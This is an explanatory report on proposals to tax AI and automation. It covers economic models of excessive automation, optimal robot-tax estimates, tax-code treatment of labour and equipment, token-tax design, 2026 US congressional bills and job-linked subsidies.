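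If an AI system costs $62,000, the firm in the earlier example saves $2,590 by replacing its employee, who costs $64,590. But unless the employee finds another job, the government loses at least $4,590 in payroll tax. The firm and the government together are then at least $2,000 worse off, before counting the employee's own loss.

A modest tax suits this problem because it stops the replacements that save least and lets the others go ahead. A 5% tax would add $3,100 to the cost of the $62,000 system, enough to save a job that costs the firm $64,590. It would add only $2,750 to the cost of a $55,000 system, and the firm would still replace the employee. The argument applies to fewer jobs as AI gets cheaper, because a system that did the same work for $5,000 would not be so-so.

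A compute tax is a charge on computing power or on the chips and data centres that supply it. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu, calls it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Michel, 2026, *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*). Some politicians agree, including the American congressman Greg Casar, who proposes an AI tax in *Tax AI, Create Jobs*.

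Slowing automation could make sense even when the technology is well worth adopting. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi point out that displaced workers often cannot borrow enough to support themselves while they retrain, and that firms do not take this hardship into account. They conclude that automation should proceed at half its current speed, according to *Study* (2022), Dartmouth's summary of their research. Zorzi wants a tax to slow adoption while workers move to new jobs.

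### The AI Layoff Trap

In these arguments, the firm gains from automation and the worker loses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms can automate so much that their owners lose too, because workers are also customers.

This example of the mechanism converts the paper's illustrative values into dollars. Seven identical firms make up an industry. Each has 100 tasks and pays a different worker $100 to do each one. AI can do any task for $30, saving $70, but integrating it gets harder with each task, so the integration cost rises steadily from nothing for the first to $100 for the last. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products. When they lose their jobs, new work or benefits replace 30% of their wages, so each loses $70 of income and spends $35 less on those products.

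The seven firms share that $35 loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses $5 in sales and its six rivals lose the other $30. Each firm therefore compares its $70 saving with a $5 loss and keeps automating until the integration cost reaches $65, which happens at 65 tasks. If the firms made the decision together, they would count the whole $35 loss and stop at 35 tasks.

The extra automation hurts the owners. Each firm earns $612.50 more than it did before AI arrived if every firm automates 35 tasks, but only $162.50 more if every firm automates 65. A firm that stopped at 35 while the others continued to 65 would earn $287.50 less than before AI, because it would suffer from its rivals' layoffs without making the same savings. Firms therefore have no reason to hold back alone, even if they all foresee the lower profits.

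Let *s* be the saving on each task, ℓ the spending the industry loses, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which integration costs rise. As long as the results fall between 0 and 1, each firm automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the share that maximises the firms' combined profit is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which is zero for a monopoly, because it bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of firms.

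Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or $30 here. The tax reduces the saving to $40, and every firm stops at 35 tasks. Other policies do less in the model. A tax on profits takes the same proportion whether a firm automates 35 tasks or 65, so it does not change which is more profitable. A universal basic income raises sales but does not change the incentive to automate. Retraining and profit-sharing narrow the gap but do not close it. If firms agreed to automate less, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

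The proposed tax depends on wages, not on the price of AI, so if AI's cost fell from $30 to $3 a task, the right tax would still be $30. A token tax set as a percentage of the price would fall by 90%. But cheaper AI would also raise the amount of automation that is best for the industry, from 35 tasks to 62. Without the tax, firms would automate 92. So even a model built to show excessive automation implies that replacing most of the workers is best for the industry when AI is cheap.

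Owners might also oppose the tax, even though it is meant to help them. Each firm would pay $1,050, leaving it $437.50 worse off than before AI arrived unless it got some of the money back. A rebate to the firms would solve this, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers, whose purchases would return only part of it to the firms.

### How much depends on the assumptions

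The 30-task gap in the example depends heavily on workers spending half their income in the industry that employs them, which is unrealistic for an insurer or a software company. If they spent 2% there, each layoff would cost the industry $1.40 in sales and the gap would shrink to about one task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs also reduce spending in every other sector. They may well be right about the total damage, but software firms would lose very little from each other's layoffs because most of the lost spending would fall on other sectors. Their owners would gain from a tax only if it also restrained automation in the rest of the economy.

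The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry and that no foreign firm competes. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits there, the gap narrows, but it closes only if that spending replaces what the workers no longer buy. They concede that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest border charges like those some governments use for carbon. The model's firms are also identical, so none can permanently take customers from another. In practice, a market leader might gain enough from its rivals' decline to prefer no restraint at all.

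Another difficulty is that customers benefit from lower costs. Albrecht, an economist who opposes AI taxes, makes this point in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a different argument that AI layoffs destroy demand. When AI reduces a software company's revenue, he notes, it also reduces costs for the company's customers, and prices across the economy adjust. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas hold output fixed in their basic model. In an extension where AI produces more than a worker does, they accept that their measure of welfare understates consumers' gains.

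They do not claim that the trap has already closed. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little. Falling profits across an industry during mass layoffs would be evidence of the trap, but they say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to cause this.

### Why most models recommend a small robot tax

Economists who study taxation usually start from a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It implies that governments should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods, because such taxes reduce what the economy can produce. Governments should instead let firms produce as efficiently as they can and redistribute afterwards.

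The result assumes that a government can tax different kinds of worker at different rates. In practice, a bookkeeper and a programmer with the same income pay the same income tax. A robot tax partly makes up for this by discouraging the use of robots. That raises the pay of the workers robots replace relative to the pay of those they assist, so income tax needs to do less redistribution.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) calculates an optimal robot tax of 5.1% for the decade beginning in 2018, 2.2% for the next, 0.6% for the third, and zero after that. In the model, people choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and cannot switch later. The tax protects those who chose routine work before automation became cheap. Once they retire, the tax has no purpose, and keeping it would weaken young people's incentive to choose non-routine work. The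 history of telephone operators fits this reasoning fairly well, since most of the losses fell on women already in the job.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) estimate the best tax on robots to accompany the income tax. Their main estimate is 4.28%, with a range from 3.78% to 6.42%. They use existing estimates of how industrial robots changed wages across the American pay distribution between 1990 and 2007, and avoid detailed assumptions about how people and robots work together. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, gives a lower range for the same study, 1% to 3.7%.

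The tax is small because robots had only a small effect on relative pay. In the estimates, 10% more robots widened the pay gap between neighbouring tenths of the workforce by roughly 0.05%, or $2.50 on a gap of $5,000. Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, because each extra robot then adds less to inequality.

Uwe Thuemmel's model distinguishes routine workers, non-routine manual workers and non-routine office workers, and lets pay vary within each group. Rebelo and colleagues describe its numerical results as broadly consistent with their own.

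A tax of this size would hardly delay replacement. By the delay formula in the previous section, a 5.1% tax would postpone it by about a week if AI prices fell 13-fold a year, and by less than six months if they fell 10% a year. The tax in the Layoff Trap example is far higher, at $30 on a task that AI does for $30, or 100%. The taxes differ mainly because displaced workers lose much of their income in the Layoff Trap, while in the robot tax models people can always find work at some wage, so automation makes some of them poorer but does not leave firms short of customers.

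The robot figures may not apply to AI. Industrial robots mostly affected factory work, and the United States had only about 1.2 for every thousand workers in 2007. If AI mainly reduces the pay of well-paid office workers, it could narrow the wage gap, and the same reasoning would then favour a subsidy.

### What slowing down would cost

Watson of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argues that taxing investment reduces output and, in the long run, wages. Workers produce more with better equipment, and employers compete to hire productive workers. Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that firms respond to taxes on capital by investing less, so much of the burden falls on workers. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) predicts that automation will lower prices and eventually create more jobs than it removes, and calls for training and better unemployment insurance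 instead of a tax.

The evidence from industrial robots is mixed. Watson cites research on 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, which found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked, although low-skilled workers may have lost out. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the United States, one more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by about 0.4% and lowered employment. They compared local labour markets, a method that can easily miss gains to customers elsewhere in the country. Neither study offers much evidence about software that can do office work.

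Consumers would lose more directly. Suppose an accountant charges $300 to prepare a tax return and an AI service charges $30. A tax that doubled the price of the AI service would cost each customer $30 more, and one high enough to keep the accountant competitive would cost $270 more. People who cannot afford $300 would then go without. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, accepts that a compute tax would slow automation, but lists drug discovery, weather forecasting and medical imaging among the services it would make more expensive. Michel adds that the cost would build up whenever one firm that uses AI buys from another, so products with long supply chains would carry the most tax.

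This objection is much weaker against a tax on so-so automation, because consumers would lose little. But such a tax is hard to target in practice, since a tax on compute makes a hospital's scan reader more expensive as well as a supermarket's chatbot.

Some supporters of AI taxes also dispute the economics. The usual argument that capital taxes hurt workers assumes that machines need people to operate them. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics would undermine this assumption, as TaxProf Blog reports. Albrecht replies that the usual argument holds until robots have completely taken over. Both views could be right for different periods, and the case for taxing capital would then get stronger as AI gets better at working alone. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026) accepts that a compute tax is inefficient but defends it as an emergency measure for a government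 that has nearly exhausted its better taxes and still faces a debt crisis.

### What counts as a robot?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that a legislature could write a law taxing AI. "What counts as one robot?" he asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). He has the same doubt about tokens, which software can divide and rearrange in many ways. Albrecht expects that a narrow definition would let firms avoid the tax by relabeling their computing, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor.

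Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, offer a partial answer. They would charge a token tax at the point of sale, in the country where the customer uses the AI, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving a data centre abroad. AI companies already count tokens to bill for them, so Holtz-Eakin's objection is less serious than it sounds for paid services. It is more serious for firms that download a model and run it on their own machines, because they receive no bill. A tax on revenue would avoid having to compare one company's tokens with another's, but it would miss these firms too.

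A harder problem is that a token tax falls on all uses of AI, including those that don't replace workers. A lawyer who checks a contract with AI may use as many tokens as a firm that has dismissed its lawyer. Tax authorities would have to distinguish between these cases to apply the tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and audits, but a firm that grows without hiring would be hard to assess.

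Governments could instead cut payroll tax, which would make employing people cheaper without making AI more expensive, but would reduce government revenue. Albrecht would correct any bias towards machines in the existing tax code before adding a new tax on them. Michel disputes that the American tax code favours machines by much.

### What politicians propose

Parliaments talk far more about speeding up AI than about restraining it. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to classify what each speaker wanted done. They checked samples of the model's decisions against those of human coders.

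| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker safeguards, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income |

The figure for restriction overstates interest in protecting jobs. Copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media made up 36.1% of that category, and safeguards against displacement only 27.2%. This suggests that about 6% of all responses concerned such safeguards, although Chueri and Törnberg treat the breakdown by topic as exploratory.

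Only radical-left parties mainly favoured restriction. Greens were evenly divided, and social democrats leaned towards adoption. Radical-right parties promoted AI, as the mainstream right did, even though earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Parties in government were more enthusiastic about AI than parties in opposition.

What politicians say in speeches may not become law, and AI and work took up less than 1% of parliamentary debate even in 2026. Visible job losses could also change what politicians talk about. But the low figure for compensation is a problem for opponents of a tax on machines, who argue that a country should let automation increase its output and then help the people who lose by it. Politicians often offer those people training, which can take years and may not lead to a job, but seldom propose to replace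 their lost income.

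## Whether taxes change the choice between machines and workers

Taxes already affect whether an employer chooses a worker or a machine, even without a tax on AI. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. The government taxes income from equipment and software much more lightly, and some economists think this leads firms to automate work that people could do almost as cheaply.

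### How the tax code treats wages and equipment

The employer in the earlier example pays $4,590 in payroll tax on a $60,000 salary. The employee pays the same amount, plus income tax. Nobody pays payroll tax on a machine. The firm pays tax on the profit the machine helps it earn, after deducting the machine's cost, and the timing of that deduction affects its value.

Suppose a firm that pays 21% corporate tax buys $100,000 of equipment. If it can deduct the whole cost at once, as bonus depreciation allows, it saves $21,000 in tax immediately. If it has to spread the deductions evenly over five years, it saves the same total, but at a discount rate of 7% those savings are worth only $18,426 today. Bonus depreciation is therefore worth $2,574 to the firm, or about 2.6% of the price. If the firm would otherwise have to spread the deductions over ten years, the benefit is about 5.2%.

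Under bonus depreciation, American firms can now deduct the full cost of machinery, computers and off-the-shelf software at once. The share they could deduct immediately had fallen to 60% in 2024 and was due to fall to zero. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, permanently restored it to 100% for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. The act also lets firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States, which they previously had to spread over five years.

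Firms also deduct wages immediately, and the Tax Foundation argues that treating equipment the same way removes a bias against investment. That is fair for corporate tax alone, but the comparison changes when it includes payroll tax and the employee's income tax, which don't apply to machines. Firms can also usually deduct the interest on loans for equipment, which saves another $1,470 in the first year on a $100,000 loan at 7%. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor, has suggested withdrawing this deduction when a firm borrows to replace jobs with AI or robots, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

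Bonus depreciation has a less direct effect on AI than on factory robots, because most employers rent their AI. A firm that pays for a subscription or tokens deducts the bill as an ordinary expense, with or without bonus depreciation. The tax break goes to the owner of the data centre, and the employer gains only if the owner charges less. If half of a $15,000 computing bill pays for equipment, and the owner passes on the full 2.6% saving, the employer saves $195 a year, less than a twentieth of the payroll tax on the employee.

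The break may do more to speed up data centre construction. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists it among several tax preferences that help fund the AI boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025.

### A model in which firms automate too much

The main estimate of how much US taxes favour machines over workers comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). They calculated effective tax rates, the share of income taken in tax after deductions and exemptions. The rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. More generous depreciation rules caused about half of that fall.

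They then put these rates into a model of the whole economy. In the model, machines' advantage over people varies by task, and firms automate up to the point where a machine and a worker cost the same. A higher tax on labour moves that point, so firms also automate tasks in which machines are barely cheaper, the so-so automation described earlier.

To find the best tax rates, Acemoglu and colleagues considered how much less people would work, save and invest if taxes were higher. The effect on work is similar in size to the effect on saving and investment, which on its own would suggest similar tax rates on labour and capital. But bargaining over pay and other imperfections in the labour market already keep employment too low, so the best rate in their model is lower for labour (18.22%) than for capital (26.65%). This is roughly the reverse of actual policy.

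A legislature might be unable to cut labour taxes that far. The model also includes smaller reforms based on an "automation tax", which applies only where a machine takes over work better suited to people. At a rate of 10.15%, firms automate such a task only if it reduces their costs by more than 10.15%. An AI system that cost $55,000 would still replace the $64,590 employee in the earlier example, because it saves 14.8%, but a system that cost $62,000 would not.

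| Reform in the model | Change in employment | Change in labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on both labour and capital | +4.02% | +0.78 percentage points |
| Automation tax of 10.15%, other taxes unchanged | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, with the capital tax cut from 10% to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

The most effective of the modest reforms, which cuts the tax on capital and adds one on automation, raises employment by 1.96%. A general tax on capital discourages investment that replaces workers, but it also discourages investment in better equipment for tasks that machines already do. That equipment displaces nobody, and it can raise demand for workers in the remaining tasks.

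A 4.02% rise in employment would be more than six million jobs in a workforce of 160 million. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated this rise with a model; they did not observe firms hiring more people after a tax change. The result depends on their estimates of how workers and investors respond to tax. In the conference draft of the same paper, which Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) summarises, employment also rose, but by 6.5%, and the best labour tax was 9%, half the published figure. In the published version, the full reform improves welfare by the equivalent of only 0.38% of consumption, partly because people who work more give up time they value.

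The best taxes would not save every job either. If tax takes 25.5%, someone who costs an employer $64,590 takes home about $48,120. With a labour tax of 18.22%, the employer could provide the same take-home pay for $58,840, which is $5,750 less but still more than the $55,000 AI system. A higher tax on capital would narrow the remaining gap a little, but it would not apply to the part of the $55,000 that pays for people to supervise the system.

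### What tax breaks did in factories

Studies of bonus depreciation, a tax break for equipment, have found that employment rises where the break is worth most, the opposite of what we would expect if cheaper equipment led firms to replace people. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, whose work Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite, compared American counties according to how much their industries stood to gain from the break. In counties at the 75th percentile of exposure, investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2% relative to counties at the 25th percentile. Wages did not change.

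In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), the same three economists, with Curtis and Roberts, studied individual manufacturing plants using confidential census data from 1997 to 2011. Congress introduced bonus depreciation nationwide, so no group of plants went without it, but it was worth more to industries that use long-lived machinery. Those industries would otherwise wait years for their deductions, so they gain more from taking them at once. Curtis and colleagues compared plants in the industries that gained most with other plants, before and after the policy began.

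The plants that benefited most from the tax break increased investment by about 16% and employment by about 8% relative to other plants. Employment rose especially among production workers, the group that machines might be expected to replace. Neither average pay nor productivity improved. Curtis and colleagues conclude that the tax break reduced the plants' costs, so they produced more and used more of everything, including labour. They also estimate that production workers and equipment were complements, meaning that a plant with more machines needed more people to run them.

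This study is better evidence than a model about what firms do, because it follows real plants through a real tax change, but it is weaker evidence about total employment. A plant that expands may take orders from a plant in a less favoured industry or compete with it for workers. Comparing the two would then add the second plant's loss to the first plant's gain when estimating the policy's effect. The study rules out the tax break causing large job losses at the plants that used it, but it doesn't show how many jobs the country gained.

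### Whether both findings can be right

A machine can replace workers in one task even as the factory hires more people overall. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 units a day, and new equipment reduces the labour needed for each unit by 5%. The factory can now make 1,000 units with 95 people. If lower costs let it sell 10% more, it needs 104.5. Whether economists find replacement or growth therefore depends on whether they study the task or the whole payroll.

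Curtis and colleagues examine whether a tax break for equipment raised employment at the plants that used it, while Acemoglu and colleagues examine whether the government could have done better with the same money. Acemoglu and colleagues write that lower labour taxes, or lower capital taxes combined with an automation tax, would raise employment "much more" than the capital tax cuts of 2000 to 2018. Those cuts could still have created some jobs, so bonus depreciation may have helped factory workers, but at a high cost.

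The case for an automation tax is strongest if much of the investment that tax breaks encourage is in so-so automation, meaning machines that replace workers but raise productivity only slightly. The factory evidence suggests that most of the investment tax breaks encouraged in manufacturing before 2011 was not of this kind.

There are good reasons to doubt that the factory results carry over to AI. Workers had to load, run and repair the machinery of the 2000s. An AI system that handles customer complaints may need a supervisor, but one supervisor can probably watch a great many conversations. Sales also have to rise much more to protect jobs as AI takes over a larger share of the work. If a machine removes a share *a* of the labour in each unit, output has to rise by *a*/(1 − *a*) to keep employment constant.

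| Share of labour removed | Rise in output needed to keep the same number of workers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 45% | 82% |
| 90% | 900% |

The effect on jobs will probably differ a lot between occupations, because demand can grow more for some kinds of work than for others. A factory with new machines might well find 5% more customers. Making payroll work cheaper will not create many more employees to pay, but demand for software could conceivably grow tenfold. Tax studies from the 2000s cannot show which occupations have that much unmet demand.

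### South Korea trims a tax credit

The South Korean policy often cited as a robot tax was a cut to a subsidy. Korean firms could subtract part of the cost of equipment that raised productivity, including automation, from their tax bills. The credit was 3% of the cost for large firms, 5% for medium-sized ones and 7% for small ones. From 2018 the government cut it to 1% for large firms and 3% for medium-sized ones, and kept it at 7% for small ones.

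For a large firm, the cut raised the after-credit cost of a $100,000 robot from $97,000 to $99,000. If robot prices were falling 10% a year, a firm would have had to wait about ten weeks for the old price, by the delay formula given earlier. The government soon raised the rates again, to 2%, 5% and 10% for 2020, to encourage investment. This left small firms with a bigger credit than before the cut.

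Korean factories kept buying robots after the cut. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 710 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017 and 1,000 in 2021, but the number might have grown faster without the cut. A proper test would compare large firms with small ones, whose credit stayed the same. Even then, the effect of a two-percentage-point change could easily be too small to separate from the other reasons firms buy robots. South Korea is therefore a poor guide to what a substantial tax would do.

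### How a token tax would work

A firm that pays for AI by the token makes no purchase equivalent to buying a robot in Korea. Irwin and colleagues would instead tax the firm's token bill. Under a 10% token tax, the government would collect 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer uses. They want the cloud company that runs the model to check the number of tokens processed, since AI companies can misreport it.

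The cloud company would first test the reported count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use. The last resort would be an audit with access to the model's inner workings. These checks are less independent when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does, because the company would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such companies anyway.

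Tokens are also an awkward unit to tax, because two models may divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a sentence in one language may use more tokens than its translation. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different families of models. A percentage tax on the price avoids some of this problem, since $100 of tokens produces the same revenue however the model counts them.

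Tom Steyer, a Democrat who ran for governor of California, proposed a fixed charge instead, "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large AI companies process, as Bloomberg Government reported. He did not say how large the fraction would be. If the unit were a token, a charge of a tenth of a cent would add $1,000 to the 68 cents that American businesses were paying for a million tokens in September. Even a thousandth of a cent would add $10, nearly 15 times the price. A fixed charge also would not fall as AI got cheaper. If the charge for doing an employee's work with AI were more than the employee's cost, replacing the employee would not save money, however far the price of AI fell.

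### The case for exempting businesses

Steyer's campaign said his tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. Korinek and Lockwood would do the reverse, taxing AI services that households buy, such as a chatbot subscription or a delivery by robot, and exempting AI that a company uses to produce something else. They argue that a tax on robots or computing power would discourage the investment that makes a country richer, as a tax on steel would have done during the industrial revolution. They share Michel's concern that such taxes build up along supply chains, and conclude that governments should rely less on taxing labour and more on taxing consumption. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic council that advises Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

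Irwin and colleagues also exempt AI used as a business input. They present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, and say that robot taxes remove the incentive to choose AI over people. But under the exemption, an employer that replaces a bookkeeper with AI would pay no token tax, so its break-even comparison would stay the same. The tax would mostly affect people who buy AI services for themselves. Someone choosing between an accountant and an AI tax adviser, for example, would pay more for the AI adviser.

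A consumption tax could still slow replacement if the government used the revenue to cut payroll tax. Abolishing the employer's share would reduce the cost of the employee in the example from $64,590 to $60,000. The employee would still cost more than the $55,000 AI system, but the cut would protect jobs where the difference in cost is smaller.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice applies while people still do most of the consuming. During that period, they would also tax "rents", profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile, such as those from a monopoly. They also consider a later stage in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Those companies would produce little consumption to tax, so governments might have to tax the resources the AI systems accumulate.

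### What Congress proposed in 2026

Ramzanali sorts 34 AI taxes by who pays them. Only four fall on employers for automating: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Most of the others fall on AI companies, data centres, chips or data. In a June 2026 survey for Working Families Power, a campaign group, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers.

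The three most prominent bills in Congress, all from Democrats, would mostly tax technology companies. They are Rep. Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026) and Senator Ron Wyden's data centre taxes (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026).

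| | Casar | Kelly | Wyden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would tax | The tokens a company sells or its revenue from AI, whichever raises more | Digital advertising revenue, AI use and "excess profits" | The gross receipts of data centre operators, who would also lose bonus depreciation and other tax breaks |
| Who becomes liable | Large AI companies, and firms that use open-weight models to reduce workforce costs | The largest technology companies | Operators of data centres in the United States |
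| Where the money would go | Jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care | Job programmes and higher unemployment benefits | Help for workers whom AI displaces |
| Status | Introduced in early August as H.R. 10044, with two other House Democrats | Introduced on 24 September, with no co-sponsors by the next day | Draft text published on 23 October |

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsor will have to introduce it again.

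Casar's bill is the only one of the three that links the tax to jobs. The tax would start at 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and the rate would rise if unemployment rose, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Casar says the tax would save jobs by partly offsetting the tax break for automation. At the starting rate, it would not offset much. Even if the 3% applied to the whole $55,000 cost of the AI system, and the AI company passed all of it on, the employer would pay $1,650 more and still save $7,940 by replacing the employee. The tax would have to exceed 17% to save that job, and reach 8.3% just to match the employer's payroll tax. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, a sign that AI companies could tolerate one.

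The higher rates would take effect only after unemployment had risen, when many of the jobs would already be gone. Official unemployment also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it rises in recessions unrelated to AI. The bill's rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is closer to a tax on replacing workers. A firm that dismissed ten clerks and ran a downloaded model in their place would owe the tax, but one that used the same model and never hired the clerks could argue that it had not reduced its workforce costs.

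Kelly's bill would tax AI use by the amount of data it generates. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the unit is 10 kilobytes of binary data, or roughly 1,700 words of plain English. A short video might contain a thousand units, while a decision to refuse an insurance claim could fit into one, even if it once took a person an hour. The tax would therefore depend little on how much human work an AI system replaces. Kelly's taxes on advertising and excess profits would hardly change an employer's decision, because neither rises when a firm replaces an employee with AI.

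The spending in Kelly's bill is aimed more directly at displaced workers. The bill would replace at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks and start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. Wyden's companion bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would extend unemployment insurance to more people and pay "transition wages" to workers who retrain after losing jobs to AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, is a co-sponsor. These proposals are exceptions, since politicians are generally reluctant to offer compensation.

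Wyden's excise tax would apply at a "low single-digit rate", according to a white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026). If that meant 3%, and the loss of bonus depreciation added 2.6% to the cost of equipment, a $15,000 computing bill would rise by less than $850. The tax might have a larger effect on where companies put their data centres. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, by Leddy, summarises a critique by Tax Foundation researchers, who warn that Wyden's plan does not cover foreign investment in data centres and could drive construction overseas. American employers could still rent AI from data centres abroad, so construction could move without slowing the replacement of workers. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about driving data centres abroad, but he expects demand to lead companies to build them in the United States without subsidies. If he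 is right, removing the tax breaks would save the government money and barely change the pace of replacement.

Other bills have the same emphasis. Senator Mark Warner's bill would deny bonus depreciation to data centres where AI accounts for at least 20% of use. Representative Andrea Salinas's would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Senator Bernie Sanders's would impose a one-time tax of half the shares of large AI companies. That tax could transfer a lot of wealth, but it would not raise the cost of each task AI does.

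Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that politicians are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. The two main aims, keeping workers in their jobs and raising money to help those who lose them, conflict. If a tax persuades an employer to keep a worker instead of using an AI system, it collects nothing on that system, so a government that wants to fund help for displaced workers does best with a low rate that discourages hardly any employers. The delay formula implies that the starting rate in Casar's bill would delay replacement by about four days if AI prices fell 13-fold a year, and by a little over three months if they fell 10% a year.

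## Whether subsidies tied to jobs keep people employed

A government can pay firms to keep workers instead of taxing machines. American states and cities have long tied subsidies to jobs, mostly to attract factories and offices. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the economist Timothy Bartik puts their business incentives, narrowly defined, at about $50 billion a year, including $19 billion of job creation credits. Only some of that money changes what firms do, and states wrote many of the contracts for factories that needed many workers.

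### From contract to clawback

A subsidy tied to jobs starts with a contract that sets a job target, a deadline, and a period for which the firm must keep the jobs. The contract also needs a baseline, the number of people the firm employed before the deal, so that the firm cannot count existing staff as new. The firm then reports its payroll, and a state agency audits the figures. If the firm falls short, the agency can withhold any money it has not yet paid and recover the rest through a clawback. Some of these conditions have a constitutional basis, because many American states forbid gifts of public money to private companies. *Unwrapping the Gift Clause*, by the lawyer Ziance (2026), explains why incentives need conditions to comply with this ban.

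Suppose a state pays a firm $2.5 million, or $25,000 a job, to add 100 jobs and keep them for five years. As in the earlier example, an employee costs $64,590 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $55,000. After three years, the firm considers replacing 20 of the new employees with AI, which would save it $383,600 over the two years left in the contract. If it must repay $25,000 for each missing job, it would owe $500,000, which is more than it would save, so it waits until the contract ends, when it can replace all 20 without repaying anything.

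The clawback in this example delays the replacement by two years. If the price of the AI system halved, the clawback would not delay the replacement that long, because the firm would then save almost $1.5 million over the same two years.

A clawback also has no effect if the government won't enforce it, and officials have reasons not to. Demanding the money back could push a struggling firm to close or leave, and it draws attention to a failed deal that politicians had celebrated. The terms may also let officials decide whether to demand repayment. Under New Jersey's 2024 tax credit for AI businesses, for example, the state's development agency "may" recapture the money from a firm that breaks its agreement, according to Thomson Reuters' *New Jersey creates new credit for AI businesses*.

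Michigan made a similar choice with Switch, a data centre company that promised 1,000 jobs in 2015 in return for tax breaks. By the 2022 deadline it had created 26. The state responded by changing the deal's definition of a job, so Switch kept a tax break worth an estimated $1 million a year, as House reported in *Data centers create few jobs* (2024). That is about $38,000 a year for each of the 26 jobs. Switch says it still intends to meet its long-term goals.

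### How many firms needed the money

Even a firm that keeps every promise may have planned to create the jobs anyway. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Bartik reviews 34 estimates from 30 studies of how often incentives change firms' decisions about where to locate, expand or keep jobs. He concludes that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2% to 25% of the firms that receive it. He adds that many of the studies are biased towards finding an effect, so the true share could well be near the bottom of that range.

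A subsidy costs much more per job secured than per job subsidized, because most of the subsidized jobs would exist without it. If a state pays $5,000 a year for each job and a quarter of the jobs depend on the money, it spends $20,000 a year on each job it secures. If only 2% depend on it, the cost is $250,000 a year, which is several times what most of those workers earn.

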